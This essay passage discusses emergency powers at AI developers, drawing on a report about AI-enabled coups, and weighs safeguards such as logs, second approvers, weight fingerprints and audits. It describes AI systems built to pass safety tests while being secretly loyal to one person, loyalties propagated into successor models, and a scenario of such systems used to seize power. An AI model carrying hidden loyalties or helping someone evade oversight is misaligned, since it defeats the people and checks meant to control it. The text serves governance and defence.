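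Emergency powers in an AI company would matter much more if its systems became powerful enough to help someone take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The danger it describes depends on systems far more capable than those that existed when it came out in April 2025. It makes no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

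Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay, and engineers can go to the press. AI could remove this check in three ways.

A leader could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to her alone. She could also have systems built that pass safety tests but are secretly loyal to her. AI systems that do research could build the same loyalty into their successors, until a compromised system was running part of the military. A few people could also get exclusive access to the most capable models. A chief executive might demand unmonitored access on the grounds that it would make her more productive or reduce the company's legal risk, and a head of state might cite national security.

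An emergency would provide another excuse for giving a few people exclusive access to a model. Suppose a developer halts internal use of its best model after an incident but lets three executives keep using it to manage the response. Those three would have abilities that nobody else in the company had, and few people would be able to notice how they used them, even though almost everyone would see the arrangement as a safety measure. A stop should therefore apply to executives too, with exceptions only for investigators whose work others can see.

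Someone can misuse emergency powers with good intentions. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of a government AI project fears that military officials will misuse his technology, so he makes every future system secretly loyal to him. He later uses combat robots to surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Because he believes throughout that he is preventing a disaster, a rule that forbade only selfish uses of emergency power would not stop him.

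Davidson and colleagues recommend internal rules that would make such a plan harder to carry out:

- The company logs how staff use powerful models and reviews the logs against each person's duties.
- Access to a model without its usual safeguards requires permission from several people.
- Different teams control different stages of development, and more than one person reviews the code.
- Staff record a digital fingerprint of a finished model's weights in several places, so that anyone who later alters the model leaves evidence.
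- Independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, with access to the training data and the inside of the model.
- An independent board oversees management, and whistleblowers have secure channels and protection from retaliation.

The security measures must work against the most senior people in the company, which few corporate systems are designed to do. The report also proposes that AI systems refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. This is useful because an executive who has replaced her staff with AI would otherwise face no refusals. But the proposal assumes that the executive can't retrain the model to comply.

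The authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures on her way to seizing power. But they argue that some, such as government oversight, are outside her control, and that a leader may never think of seizing power unless she sees a clear opportunity. This is plausible for leaders who would drift into abuse, but less so for a determined one. The measures also slow ordinary research, and detailed logs can expose a company to lawsuits, so even an honest executive has reasons to weaken them.

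Davidson and colleagues oppose merging AI development into one national project unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, because no rival would be left to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties. Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards for such a project and includes internal power grabs among the crises it should plan for.

### What each safeguard costs in time

The table applies five safeguards to the failures set out at the start.

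| Safeguard | Helps most against | Weakness | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who benefits | A leader's override; a faction's stop | A second approver may be unreachable, so nobody uses the power | Minutes to hours |
| No changes to the charter or board during an emergency | A leader or faction that wants lasting control | May protect directors who refuse to act | None for the stop itself; possibly weeks for a change of leadership |
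| Narrow scope | Government coercion; emergencies that never end | The fault may be wider than the order | A new decision for each extension |
| Logs | Secret overrides; false alarms by insiders | Reveal misuse but do not prevent it | Seconds if automatic; longer if staff must write reasons |
| Protected dissent | A leader's override; unused powers | Little help against a government | None, unless an objection suspends the decision; then hours |

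The separation needed depends on the kind of power. A manager with a launch date should not be able to waive a test on his own model. Someone could halt a project in order to take it over, so the person who orders a halt should not receive the project's computers, staff or leadership while the halt lasts.

Requiring a second approver needn't cause much delay if several people are eligible. Suppose each of five approvers has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes. If an override needs two particular people, both will answer in time only 49% of the time (0.7²). If any two of the five will do, at least two will answer in time 97% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴). But an executive could then call the two most likely to agree. Software could prevent this by sending the request to all five at once and letting any of them object.

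A ban on changing the charter or board during an emergency would block Hindenburg's tactic of removing the body that could overrule him. At Anthropic, however, a general ban could backfire by stopping the Long-Term Benefit Trust from replacing directors who refused to halt a dangerous training run. The ban should therefore bind whoever invoked the emergency, leave independent bodies free to act, and let the board dismiss a chief executive who defies an order to stop. A developer would probably need to put the ban in its certificate of incorporation so that management couldn't amend it alone.

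Narrow scope suits overrides. A waiver could cover one test, one model and one day. Narrow scope also reduces a government's leverage, since an order to disable a single function threatens a company much less than an order to shut everything down. Narrow stops are riskier, because the first report of an incident rarely shows how far the fault extends. A developer might reasonably halt too much at first and narrow the stop as it learns more.

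Logs take almost no time when software writes them, and they protect engineers who stop a run for good reasons as well as exposing those who stop one without good reason. They work only if the people they might incriminate can't edit them. Logging may also lead an engineer to wait too long for more evidence before stopping a run, because she knows that any mistake will be recorded. The company should promise in advance not to punish anyone for ordering a stop in good faith.

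Protecting dissent helps prevent both reckless overrides and failures to act, because a worker who can't get a run stopped can go to someone who can. American law protects certain disclosures by contractors' staff only if they concern a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse would extend protection in a government project to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard suits AI better, because the evidence is often ambiguous until late. An objection might reasonably suspend an override for a few hours, but it should not suspend an order to stop, or a single employee could restart a dangerous run by complaining. Dissent also requires human employees, and Davidson and colleagues want them to keep their influence over AI development even once AI could replace them.

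These internal safeguards do little against a government that wants to coerce a company, so limits on officials have to come from outside the company, mainly from statutes and courts. Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that give both the developer and the government a veto over particularly dangerous projects. They also recommend more government oversight of developers. Because this would give officials more opportunities to apply pressure, they want information to go to legislators from all major parties as well as to the executive.

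Failure to use an emergency power is the hardest problem to fix, because almost every safeguard against misuse adds a step or a risk for the person who has to act. A developer can limit this problem by requiring only an automatic log for an engineer's first short stop. Overrides, long extensions and exclusive access to a halted model would still need a second approver from the outset, because an hour's delay in these cases seldom puts anyone in danger.
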